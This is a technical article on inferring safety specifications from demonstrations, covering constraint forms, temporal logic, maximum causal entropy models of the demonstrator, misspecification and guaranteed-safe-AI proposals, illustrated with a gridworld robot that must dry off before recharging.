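# Inferring safety specifications from demonstrations of agent behaviour

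## What a safety specification is and what inferring one involves

A safety specification is a rule that separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. It may name states an agent must avoid, set the order in which things must happen, or limit the risk the agent may take. Engineers usually write such rules by hand, but people also follow many rules they have never written down and could not easily state. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver merging onto a motorway, who can leave a small gap in slow, dense traffic but needs a much larger one at speed in bad weather. Nobody has a formula for the right gap, but recordings of competent drivers are easy to get. Specification inference is the attempt to recover the rule from such recordings. Each recording is called a demonstration, and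 the human or machine that produced it is the demonstrator.

### A robot, a charger and a detour

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presents a toy problem that contains most of the difficulties of inferring a specification. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of coloured tiles. It must reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, and never touch a red tile, which is lava. Blue tiles are water, and a robot that has stepped on one must dry off on a brown tile before it goes to yellow.

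Suppose an observer knows that the robot must recharge and stay out of the lava, but doesn't know the drying rule. She watches the robot cross a blue tile, come within a few steps of a charger, turn away, go to a brown tile and only then return to recharge. A robot with only those two requirements would have had no reason to take this longer route, so the observer has evidence of another requirement that the short route would have broken.

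One recording is not enough to identify the requirement. Perhaps the robot must visit brown before every recharge, or only after touching water, or the tiles on the short route are off limits for some other reason. A second recording, of a robot that avoided the water and went straight to yellow over those same tiles, would rule out both a ban on the tiles and a rule requiring brown before every recharge. In the original experiment, a human operator gives five demonstrations to teach the drying rule to a robot that already knows the rest.

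A demonstration can be informative even if the agent fails at the task. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) show an agent that heads for a yellow tile, gets blown off course by wind and never completes the task. A reader can still tell what the agent was trying to do by comparing the actions it chose with those it could have chosen and where they would probably have led. Inference from demonstrations therefore needs a model of the world, whereas ordinary learning from labelled good and bad examples does not.

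### The problem stated formally

The usual model of the world is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward for each state, with the next state depending only on the current state and action. Take the reward away, since nobody knows what the demonstrator was after, and this remains:

M = (S, s₀, A, δ)

Here S is the set of states, s₀ the starting state, A the set of actions, and δ(s, a, s′) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A trace ξ is a sequence of τ state-action pairs. A specification φ is a set of traces, the acceptable ones:

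φ ⊆ (S × A)^τ

Treating a specification as a set of traces makes specifications easy to combine. The intersection of two specifications contains the traces that satisfy both, and the union contains the traces that satisfy at least one. Any trace outside a specification φ violates it.

Under this definition, there are far too many specifications to consider them all. An eight-by-eight grid with four actions has 256 state-action pairs, so there are 2⁸⁰ sequences of ten steps and 2 raised to the power 2⁸⁰ sets of such sequences. Someone therefore has to choose a far smaller collection Φ, the candidate class, for the inference to pick from. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who call it a concept class, used one with 930 candidates that a short grammar generated from the four tile colours.

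Given the world M, a collection of demonstrations X and a candidate class Φ, the task is to find the specification with the highest posterior probability:

φ* ∈ arg max over φ in Φ of Pr(φ | M, X), where Pr(φ | M, X) ∝ Pr(X | M, φ) · Pr(φ)

The likelihood, Pr(X | M, φ), is the probability of seeing these demonstrations from a demonstrator who is trying to satisfy φ. Calculating it requires a model of how the demonstrator acts, and the common models are based on the principle of maximum entropy. The prior, Pr(φ), is the probability of φ before taking the demonstrations into account.

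Both factors are needed, as two extreme candidates show. A specification that accepts every trace is consistent with any demonstrations, and one that accepts only the recorded traces is consistent with those demonstrations. A useful specification lies between them, but counting satisfied demonstrations will not find it, since every demonstration satisfies both extremes. One remedy is to measure how much more often the demonstrator satisfies a candidate than an agent acting at random would.

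An abstract rule also differs from the set of traces that satisfy it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out that "avoid lava" is satisfied by one set of traces on one map and a different set once the tiles move. Anyone who wants to reuse the result elsewhere has to infer the abstract rule.

### The forms a specification can take

Choosing a candidate class starts with choosing a form. Six are in common use.

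| Form | Example in the gridworld | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states or actions | Never enter a red tile | History: yellow is fine for a dry robot and wrong for a wet one |
| Budget on cumulative cost | Expected steps in lava per run: at most 0.1 | How the cost spreads across runs |
| Chance constraint | Probability of touching lava in a run: at most 1 in 100 | How bad a violation is once it happens |
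| Temporal-logic formula | After blue, brown must come before yellow | Amounts and probabilities, in the basic logics |
| Finite automaton | A monitor with the states "dry", "wet" and "failed" | Unlimited counting, and easy reading once it grows |
| Rule in natural language | "Dry off before you recharge" | A fixed boundary between good and bad traces |

**Bans, budgets and chances.** A cost budget assigns a cost c(s, a) to each state-action pair and limits its expected discounted total, where the discount factor γ makes later costs count for less:

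E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

This classifies policies (ways of choosing actions) as safe or unsafe, not single traces. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single run may exceed ε as long as the average does not. For example, suppose each step in lava has a cost of 1, ε is 0.1 and there is no discounting. A robot that touches lava for one step in one run out of ten meets the budget, and so does a robot that sits in lava for ten steps in one run out of a hundred. The budget doesn't distinguish between them because their average cost is the same, but whether they are equally safe depends on the lava.

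If ε is zero and no costs are negative, the budget becomes a ban on incurring any cost. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the forbidden set as all pairs with non-zero cost, and the inverse problem as recovering that set from the traces of an agent that respects it. The paper defends this restriction by arguing that safety rules are often absolute. That is reasonable when actions have deterministic outcomes. But if wind can push the robot into lava from any neighbouring tile, an absolute ban may leave it no permitted route to the charger. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) raises this objection to most of the earlier work.

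A chance constraint is similar to a budget but not identical. Liu and colleagues also describe constraints that assign a cost to a whole trace. If every trace that touches lava has a cost of 1, however long it stays there, and every other trace has a cost of 0, then the expected cost equals the probability of touching lava. Limiting that cost gives a chance constraint. The step-by-step budget also counts every further step in the lava. Inferring the permitted level of risk from the demonstrations is a separate problem from choosing between these forms.

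**Temporal logic.** None of those forms, applied to single tiles, can state the drying rule, which needs a language that can express order. A trace through blue, then brown, then yellow is acceptable, but a trace through brown, then blue, then yellow is not.

The standard one for robots is linear temporal logic, which Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build up from a few operators. G a means that a always holds, F a that it eventually holds, X a that it holds at the next step, and a U b that a holds until b does. So "G ¬red" keeps the robot out of the lava and "F yellow" sends it to a charger. For inference from finished recordings it is often handier to look backwards, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use three past-facing operators:

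- H a, "historically a": a has held at every step so far.
- P a, "once a": a held at some step in the past.
- a S b, "a since b": b held at some point, and a has held at every step after the last time it did.

With these the drying rule becomes

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown))

This means that whenever the robot was on yellow after having been on blue, it had also visited brown and had not touched blue since that visit.

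Small slips in such formulas can have large effects. Tumova and colleagues specify that a robot should avoid an epoxy floor with the clause "¬G epoxy". By their own definitions, this only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some moment. Requiring it to stay off the epoxy at all times takes "G ¬epoxy". Even specialists writing a tutorial can transpose two symbols, so hand-written specifications deserve checking as much as inferred ones do.

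Basic linear temporal logic also cannot express quantities or deadlines. Signal temporal logic adds numerical thresholds and time windows, so a specification can require an agent to keep a minimum distance from people or recharge within ten minutes. Probabilistic extensions add limits on how likely an event may be.

**Automata.** A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a trace step by step. The automaton for the drying rule starts in "dry", moves to "wet" on blue, and returns to "dry" on brown. If it reads yellow while in "wet", it moves to "failed" and stays there.

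Reward machines are finite automata that output rewards as they run. Whether they are less expressive than linear temporal logic depends on how expressivity is measured. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks them lower because they cannot express requirements on infinite sequences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proves that each can express tasks the other cannot. It compares formalisms by the rankings of policies they can produce, and a machine that outputs numbers can rank policies in ways that a true-or-false formula cannot.

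The dispute mostly disappears in specification inference, where traces have a fixed finite length. Any set of such traces is finite, so both an automaton and a formula can describe it. The descriptions differ in length, which matters a good deal for methods that favour short ones.

**Natural language.** Anyone can write and read "dry off before you recharge", but the sentence does not determine a set of traces until someone decides whether a splash counts as getting wet and whether half-dry counts as dry. Language models now do much of this interpreting, with mixed results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. This is thin evidence, since it comes from a single benchmark and the review gives most of its main findings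 the lowest grade of certainty. The kind of error matters more than the exact rate, because such translations are usually well-formed and so nothing flags the wrong ones.

### What the vocabulary cannot name

Every form of specification except a list of states depends on a vocabulary, which consists of a set of basic statements, such as "the robot is on blue", and a labelling that marks which of them hold in each state. Inference can only find specifications that the vocabulary can express.

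If the gridworld's vocabulary had no label for brown, brown tiles would look like plain floor. A robot that goes from blue across plain floor to yellow would then produce the same sequence of labels as one that goes from blue across brown to yellow: blue, nothing, yellow. Any rule written in this vocabulary must accept both paths or reject both. The true rule accepts only one, so it can't be written in this vocabulary, and no number of additional demonstrations would change that.

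Worse, the inference will not signal a failure, because an arg max always returns something. Without the word "brown", it may return "let some steps pass between water and charger". This specification is readable and scores high because it fits the recordings quite well, but it is wrong: it would let a robot recharge while still wet, as long as it had taken a few steps since leaving the water.

Using the grid coordinates as the vocabulary avoids the blind spot on this map, but the resulting rules are about particular squares and don't carry over to other maps.

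### Why infer a specification and not a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the older and larger research tradition, the observer infers a reward. The observer assumes that the demonstrator acts to collect a high total reward, usually a weighted sum of features such as "is red" or "is yellow", and searches for weights that make the recorded behaviour close to optimal. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia observe that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal and therefore explains any demonstrations. The observer needs a further principle to choose among the rewards that fit, and maximum entropy is again the popular choice.

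Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object to representing a task with this kind of reward for three reasons. First, a reward attached to single states cannot distinguish reaching the charger wet from reaching it dry. One can add a "wet" flag to the state, but when inferring a task, nobody knows in advance which parts of the history matter, and recording all of it makes the number of states grow exponentially. Second, rewards are hard to combine, because the result of adding one learned for recharging to one learned for drying depends on their relative scales. Third, a learned reward can fail when the environment changes slightly.

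In a simple example of this breakage, they removed the water and the drying tiles, leaving only the task of recharging while avoiding lava, and ran maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they deleted one charging tile in the top left corner but kept the same reward and discount factor, the path that maximised the reward went through the lava.

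Suppose, for example, that an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a charger and a penalty of 0.3 for each step in lava, and that a short route reaches a charger in four steps, the second of which is in lava.

- The short route through lava scores 0.69⁴ − 0.3 × 0.69², about 0.084.
- A safe route of six steps scores 0.69⁶, about 0.108, and wins.
- Remove the nearby charger, so that the safe route takes eight steps, and it scores 0.69⁸, about 0.051. The lava route wins.

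A penalty of 0.4 would have been enough in both worlds, but demonstrations from the first world cannot show this, because any penalty above roughly 0.25 makes the safe route best there.

Liu and colleagues show how to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one by replacing the reward r with r − λ*c, where c is the cost and λ* is a suitably chosen weight. In any one world, a penalty can therefore replace a constraint. But the right weight comes from solving the problem in that world, so a different world generally needs a different weight, while the constraint stays the same.

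The lava example is a single hand-built case, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. A higher discount factor or a heavier penalty would also have prevented the failure. The paper partly concedes this, but objects that somebody would have to notice the problem and tune the numbers by hand. That objection seems right, since the agent's designers would see nothing wrong until the tile disappeared. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* makes the point more broadly.

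According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), standard reinforcement learning optimises expected cumulative reward and does not guarantee that safety constraints hold at all times.

Rewards have one clear advantage over yes-or-no rules, which is that they can express trade-offs. A yes-or-no rule treats one step in lava and fifty steps in lava as the same failure. If every route to the charger breaks some rule, yes-or-no rules give no guidance about which to break. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues admit that "run as fast as possible" has no yes-or-no form. They suggest recasting it as "win the race". If every time step carries some chance of losing, an agent trying to satisfy that rule will run as fast as it can. The recasting works only when that risk exists, because without it a fast runner and a slow one satisfy the rule equally well.

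Much of the field assumes that the reward is known and infers only the constraint. In the gridworld, "reach yellow quickly" would be known and the drying rule would have to be inferred. Researchers make this assumption because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many different pairs of reward and constraint account for the same demonstrations, and fixing one narrows down the other. However, mistakes about the reward then lead to mistakes in the inferred constraint. If the demonstrator took a longer route to save battery, an observer who assumed that only speed mattered would wrongly infer that some tiles on the shorter route were forbidden.

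### Why AI safety researchers want explicit specifications

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems in critical roles should have a quantitative safety guarantee with three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Their specifications go beyond yes-or-no rules to include bounded rewards as a special case, along with probabilistic temporal logic and questions about what would have happened otherwise.

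"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of obtaining a specification from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for narrow properties are at level 3. The paper is cautious about learning specifications from data because most data sources cannot identify the true reward even in unlimited quantity, the algorithms are sensitive to what they assume about the demonstrator, and nobody can read the learned reward model. It cites Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues among the alternatives. Learning logical rules instead of rewards plainly makes the result easier to read, but the ambiguity and the dependence on the assumed demonstrator remain.

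Critics have since objected that no formal specification will capture what people mean by safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that most approaches to AI safety have the same problem, and that different people can at least inspect an explicit specification. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the whole class of world models is wrong. An inferred specification is exposed to this error twice, because the model M that the verifier relies on was also used in the likelihood that selected the rule.

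The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme built on these ideas. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that, because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, the programme would drop its plan to train specialised AI systems and put more into general tools for modelling and verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so humans need to audit these carefully. The origin of a specification and the evidence for it therefore matter more than they did when proofs took the most effort.

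### The order of the work

Inferring a specification starts with choosing a vocabulary and a form, which together define the class of candidate specifications. In the gridworld, this means deciding that tile colours matter and that rules may refer to the past. The next step is to model the demonstrator, including how reliably it chooses good actions and whether it plans for the wind. One can then score the candidates against the demonstrations, using a search when there are too many to score individually.

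Usually several candidate specifications have similar scores. To choose between them, one collects demonstrations, or asks the demonstrator questions, in situations where the candidates allow different behaviour, such as a map on which a dry robot can reach the charger without passing a brown tile. The last step, before any robot uses the chosen specification, is to test it on altered maps and on recordings that were not used to choose it.

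## Choosing a model of how the demonstrator acts

Behaviour is evidence for a rule only if the demonstrator would probably have acted otherwise without it. Suppose a robot goes around a red tile, but that is also the shortest way to the charger. An observer learns nothing about red tiles from this, since a robot with no rule about red would have gone the same way. So before she can compute the likelihood Pr(X | M, φ), she has to decide what the demonstrator would have done under each candidate rule, and she can't determine that from the recordings alone.

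Take a map with two paths to the charger. The short path crosses some tiles that may be off limits, and the long path costs two extra steps. The robot takes the long one. If the tiles are off limits, a robot that keeps the rule has only the long path left and takes it with probability 1. If they aren't, the answer depends on how good the robot is at choosing short paths. A common assumption is that it takes a path with probability proportional to e^(−β × steps), where β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly it favours better options. Then

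Pr(long path | no rule) = e^(−2β) / (1 + e^(−2β))

With β = 0.5 this comes to 0.27, so seeing the detour favours the rule by about 3.7 to 1. With β = 3 it comes to about 0.0025, and the detour favours the rule by about 404 to 1. An observer who gave the rule a 1% chance beforehand would now give it about 4% in the first case and 80% in the second. The only difference between the cases is how competent she thinks the robot is.

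More recordings can make up for a low β. Five independent detours at β = 0.5 give odds of about 711 to 1, which is higher than the odds from a single detour at β = 3. But the detours have to be independent. If the robot takes the long path out of habit, the fifth recording adds no evidence to the first, and multiplying the odds makes the observer more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Demonstrators who get it right, or nearly right

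The simplest model is exact optimality, in which the demonstrator always takes the best option the rules allow. This is the detour example with β at infinity, so a single detour proves the rule. But if the demonstrator wastes even one step, the model rules out every candidate rule that can't explain that step, including the true one.

Local optimality requires only that no small change to the path would improve it. A driver who goes left around a building can be locally optimal even if going right is shorter. Under this assumption, his choice of side isn't evidence that going right is forbidden, but the distance he keeps from the wall is evidence of how close he is allowed to get.

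Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use both kinds of optimality to learn rules for robot arms and quadrotors. They use only successful runs, because demonstrating failures, such as crashing a robot, can be unsafe. Their assumption that the demonstrator is trying to save effort supplies the information that failed runs would otherwise give. Locating a region such as "where the cup gets filled" requires only that the motion be locally optimal and the order of subtasks be allowed. Learning the rule about order also requires the demonstrator's choice of order to be good, because an arbitrary order would not show which other orders the rule excludes.

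Real runs usually miss the exact conditions for local optimality, and then no rule satisfies the equations. Chou and colleagues respond by minimising the total amount by which the conditions fail. (The same conditions can serve as an algorithm for recovering forbidden regions, which a later section describes.)

Another way to allow for imperfection is bounded suboptimality, which accepts any run that is worse than the best by no more than a fixed margin. A small change in the margin can change the conclusion, and nobody knows the right margin precisely enough to prevent this. If the short path takes four steps and the long path six, the detour is 50% worse. One detour then proves there is a rule against the short path if the margin is 40%, but even a hundred detours are no evidence of a rule if the margin is 60%.

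### Demonstrators who make mistakes at random

Boltzmann choice turns the cliff into a slope: every option has some chance, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it for single actions as

Pr(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s, a))

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. The detour example applies the same formula to whole paths, as robotics papers often do.

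The path version also follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose the observer knows some statistic, such as that the demonstrator satisfies the rule in 90% of runs. Many distributions over traces match this statistic, and she picks the most random one to avoid assuming anything she doesn't know. When each action has only one possible outcome, this gives each trace a probability proportional to e^(β × reward). This is a sensible way to forecast under ignorance, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way. Skalse and Abate cite measurable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

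Both versions are also sensitive to how the observer counts options. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes that no two actions available in a state are interchangeable. For example, if the map-maker splits the short path into two lanes that differ only by half a tile, then without a rule the long path competes with two short ones instead of one. At β = 0.5, the long path's probability falls from 0.27 to 0.16 and the odds in favour of the rule rise from 3.7 to 6.4, even though the robot and the tiles are unchanged.

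### What changes when there is wind

The plain maximum entropy model describes behaviour poorly when actions have uncertain outcomes. It assigns probabilities to finished traces, which include chance events such as gusts of wind. Because it gives higher probability to traces that end well, it raises the probability of lucky gusts as well as good choices.

Suppose an agent can take a risky route that succeeds half the time or a careful one that succeeds nine times in ten, and success is worth β = 5. The plain model gives the risky route a weight of 0.5·e⁵ + 0.5, about 74.7, and the careful route 0.9·e⁵ + 0.1, about 133.7. It therefore gives the careful route a probability of only 64%. Raising β hardly helps, because the ratio of the careful weight to the risky one cannot exceed 0.9 to 0.5. Worse, among traces that take the risky route, the model gives a success rate above 99% when the true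 figure is 50%, because it describes an agent that knows the outcome in advance.

Maximum causal entropy repairs this by allowing each action to depend only on what has already happened. The observer now looks for the policy with the most random actions, given the past at each step, that still matches the known statistic. For a yes-or-no specification φ over traces of length τ, the answer comes from a calculation that runs backwards from the end, known as the soft Bellman recursion. Writing ξₜ for the trace up to step t and sₜ for its current state:

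V(ξ_τ) = β if ξ_τ ∈ φ, and 0 otherwise

Q(ξₜ, a) = Σ over s′ of δ(sₜ, a, s′) · V(ξₜ, a, s′)

V(ξₜ) = ln Σ over a of exp(Q(ξₜ, a)), for t < τ

π(a | ξₜ) = exp(Q(ξₜ, a) − V(ξₜ))

The first line assigns a value of β to finished traces that satisfy the specification and zero to those that violate it. Q is the value of an action. It averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities δ, so a good outcome counts only in proportion to how likely it was. V is the value of a point in the trace before the agent chooses an action. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the Q values, a softened version of the maximum that an ordinary Bellman recursion would use. It gets closer to the true maximum as the differences between the Q values grow. The last line gives the policy π, in which the probability of an action depends on how far its Q value falls below V.

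In the two-route example, the routes now have values of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the agent takes the careful route 88% of the time. At β = 20 it takes that route more than 99.9% of the time, as a highly competent agent should.

Because rules like the drying rule depend on the past, the recursion works on whole histories, of which there are exponentially many. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid handling most of these separately by merging histories after which the same future behaviour would satisfy the rule. For the full gridworld task, the merged structure has 577 nodes, while an explicit table would need 2,560 entries for every state of the automaton that monitors the rule.

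Papers sometimes treat Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy as the same model, but their predictions can differ sharply. Boltzmann choice in Skalse and Abate's form assumes that the agent plays perfectly after the current action. The soft recursion in maximum causal entropy assumes that the agent will go on being noisy, and its V also grows with the number of options. If one action leads to ten follow-up actions worth 0.9 each, V after that action is 0.9 + ln 10, or about 3.2. If the only alternative leads to a single follow-up worth 1, maximum causal entropy predicts that the agent will pick the first action 90% of the time, even though it is worse, while Boltzmann choice with β = 1 predicts 48%. An observer who uses maximum causal entropy should therefore look out for places where one route merely passes through more open ground than another.

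Because Q averages over outcomes, using it also means assuming that the demonstrator is indifferent to risk. Modelling a demonstrator who gives bad outcomes extra weight requires a different recursion, which is part of the question of how much risk the demonstrator accepted.

### One failed run, scored by both models

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared the two entropy models on their example of the wind-blown agent, with its failed run as the only demonstration. They used 15-step traces, gave the agent a 1/32 probability of slipping at each step, and set the expected success rate to 0.9.

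The causal model gave the true task more than three times the relative likelihood of "avoid lava" alone, "recharge" alone, or the empty rule that accepts every trace. The non-causal model ranked the true task last, with a log likelihood relative to the empty rule of −3.17, compared with −3.16 for "recharge" and −2.83 for "avoid lava".

The reason is that the models penalise the agent for different things. Under the causal model, the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the wind's effects. The wind's probabilities are the same for every candidate task, so they cancel. This leaves only the agent's chosen actions to compare with the alternatives, given what it could have known at the time. The actions made sense for an agent trying to reach yellow and avoid red, so the run supports that task even though the agent failed.

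The non-causal model weights each trace by how it ended. Relative to chance, every trace that fails a task gets the same low weight, however sensible the agent's choices were. The model also gives too little weight to the possibility of slipping, so it doesn't predict that the agent will correct its course after a slip. As a result, a failed attempt at a task counts as evidence that the agent wasn't attempting that task.

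The last place means little, because the 0.01 gap from "recharge" is effectively a tie. It matters more that all three candidates scored below the empty rule, by factors of 17 to 24, so an observer using the non-causal model would have concluded that the agent was wandering at random. This single run was built to expose the difference between the models, so it can't show how often that difference matters in practice. In a separate test with six runs, one of them an unlabelled failure, the causal model ranked the true task first of eight candidates, with a relative log likelihood of 27 against 15 for the runner-up.

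The non-causal model is fine if actions have deterministic outcomes or the agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions in advance. It also takes less computation, because for yes-or-no specifications it has a closed-form likelihood, which the next section uses.

### Setting the rationality coefficient

It is easier to estimate how often a forklift driver succeeds than to say whether her β is 2 or 5. In the 2021 paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the user sets a competence, which is the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the specification. For each candidate specification, the program finds the β that produces this probability. Success becomes more likely as β rises, so a binary search finds the value quickly.

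The observer can estimate the agent's competence as the fraction of recordings that satisfy the candidate specification, but if she has only a few recordings, she has to set it by hand. In the failed run, that fraction was zero for the true task, so the estimate would have implied that the agent had no competence at it and that its behaviour was poor evidence of what the task was.

### Options the demonstrator did not have

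If a parked trolley missing from the observer's map had been blocking the short path in the detour example, the robot would have taken the long path with or without a rule, so the correct odds of a rule would be 1 to 1. An observer who assumes β = 3 would still put them at 404 to 1, and assuming a more competent robot would make her error larger.

The choice set is the set of things the demonstrator could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The best this user can manage is to spill three quarters of it. The robot compares this attempt with every motion the arm could make and, because most of them spill less, infers that the user wants to spill the coffee.

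They prove that, for a perfectly rational demonstrator, overestimating the choice set makes the learner overconfident, and at worst certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating it makes the learner too unsure, and at worst unable to learn anything. They therefore recommend underestimating the choice set if in doubt, by comparing each demonstration only with similar or simpler variations on it. Waiting for the demonstrator to show everything she can do takes too long. With β = 5 and only two kinds of motion, tilting the cup and flipping it over, fifty demonstrations have at most a 29% chance of including a flip.

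Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggest the opposite. In their simulations on four gridworlds, assuming the human had more options than they really did tended to make the learner underconfident, and did no harm on average, so long as the human had access to the best option. The coffee drinker did not, so that finding does not cover the coffee example. Their learner also models the human's choices as noisy, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs are for an infallible demonstrator.

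When Freedman and colleagues put the best option out of the human's reach, the average loss was 0.23 if the set of options the learner assumed the human had included everything the human could do. If the assumed set also left out some of the human's real options, the average loss was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. In the worst cases, the human's choice was the worst option in the assumed set, so the learner inferred the opposite of the truth, such as that a human trying to minimise contact with lava was seeking it out. The averages are rough because there were only 24 cases per condition, but in both papers the danger arises when the demonstrator couldn't do the best thing and the observer thinks she could.

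Jonnavittula and Losey describe underestimating the demonstrator's options as risk-averse because it leaves the learner uncertain, but an uncertain learner can still break a safety rule. If it learns nothing from the detour, it keeps its prior, and if that prior favoured "no rule here", it will drive straight across the tiles. Overestimating the options makes the learner infer bans that don't exist, while underestimating them makes it miss real ones. Which error is worse depends on what is on the short path, so it is usually better to find out what the demonstrator could have done than to decide in advance which way to err.

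### How much error the models tolerate

The choice set is only one part of the demonstrator model that can be wrong. Skalse and Abate study when a learner with any kind of wrong model still gets the right answer. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains the behaviour under its model. They then check whether this reward gives the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, the same ranking of all policies.

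| Assumed model | Still finds the best policies despite | Still ranks all policies correctly despite |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | No error at all | Nothing: the ranking is out of reach even with a correct model |
| Boltzmann choice | Any error, if the real demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some errors, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness, which amounts to a wrong β |

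Boltzmann choice works well here because an observer who uses it doesn't need to know exactly how people's mistakes are distributed, as long as the best action is also the most common one. Systematic biases are a problem because they break that condition. For example, someone who always underestimates skids will most often do the wrong thing.

None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. If a demonstrator keeps three tiles away from a ledge because she thinks the wind is strong, an observer whose model assumes a light breeze cannot explain her behaviour without a rule. The observer will therefore infer a ban on tiles that she never considered forbidden.

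These results require exactly the same best policies or ranking, so a slightly wrong discount factor counts as a failure even if it does little damage. They also concern rewards in general, and Skalse and Abate point out that the negative results may not hold when the learner considers only a restricted set of rewards. A class of yes-or-no specifications is one such set. The theorems therefore indicate where specification inference might fail, but they don't prove that it does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this theory with exact conditions for several models of behaviour, and argues that eliminating misspecification is unrealistic except perhaps in very narrow domains.

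If some error in the demonstrator model is unavoidable, it matters whether a small error there causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one reassuring result and one worrying one. The worrying result is that, with continuous actions, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs this demonstrator adversarially, changing its behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data.

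Their positive result rules such cases out by assuming that both the true and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × expected divergence between demonstrator and model

where the constant c measures how strongly the condition holds and the divergence is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. For a demonstrator with false beliefs about the dynamics, they bound this divergence in turn by 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With four actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 800. So the bound shows that better models help in the end, but it promises little about any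 model one would actually have.

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated chance or cared too much about the near future, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the bias. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the players' behaviour into the assumed model, the estimate of the pad's location improved steadily. But the experiment had only one unknown number to infer, and it represented the players' behaviour with a policy trained to imitate all ten. Inference over a class of a thousand temporal rules can go wrong in many more ways.

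*Human irrationality* (2021) compares how much a demonstrator's bias harms reward inference with how much misunderstanding that bias does. In its simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference far more than the differences between the biases did. In one example, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away for her to take into account. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

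### Noticing that no candidate fits

An observer who estimates β along with the candidates, instead of fixing it beforehand, can use it as a sign that a candidate is missing. A demonstrator who looks incompetent under every candidate may be competent at something that isn't on the list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The arm's candidate objectives combined efficiency, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop.

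The robot arm confidently inferred the correct objective, with a high β, from a perfect demonstration of "stay near the table". It also inferred the correct objective from a person's attempt at the same motion, but with a somewhat lower β. The researchers then gave it a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which was not among the objectives it could infer. The arm assigned almost equal probability to all the objectives, at the lowest values of β. A robot can treat that pattern as a reason to stop and ask.

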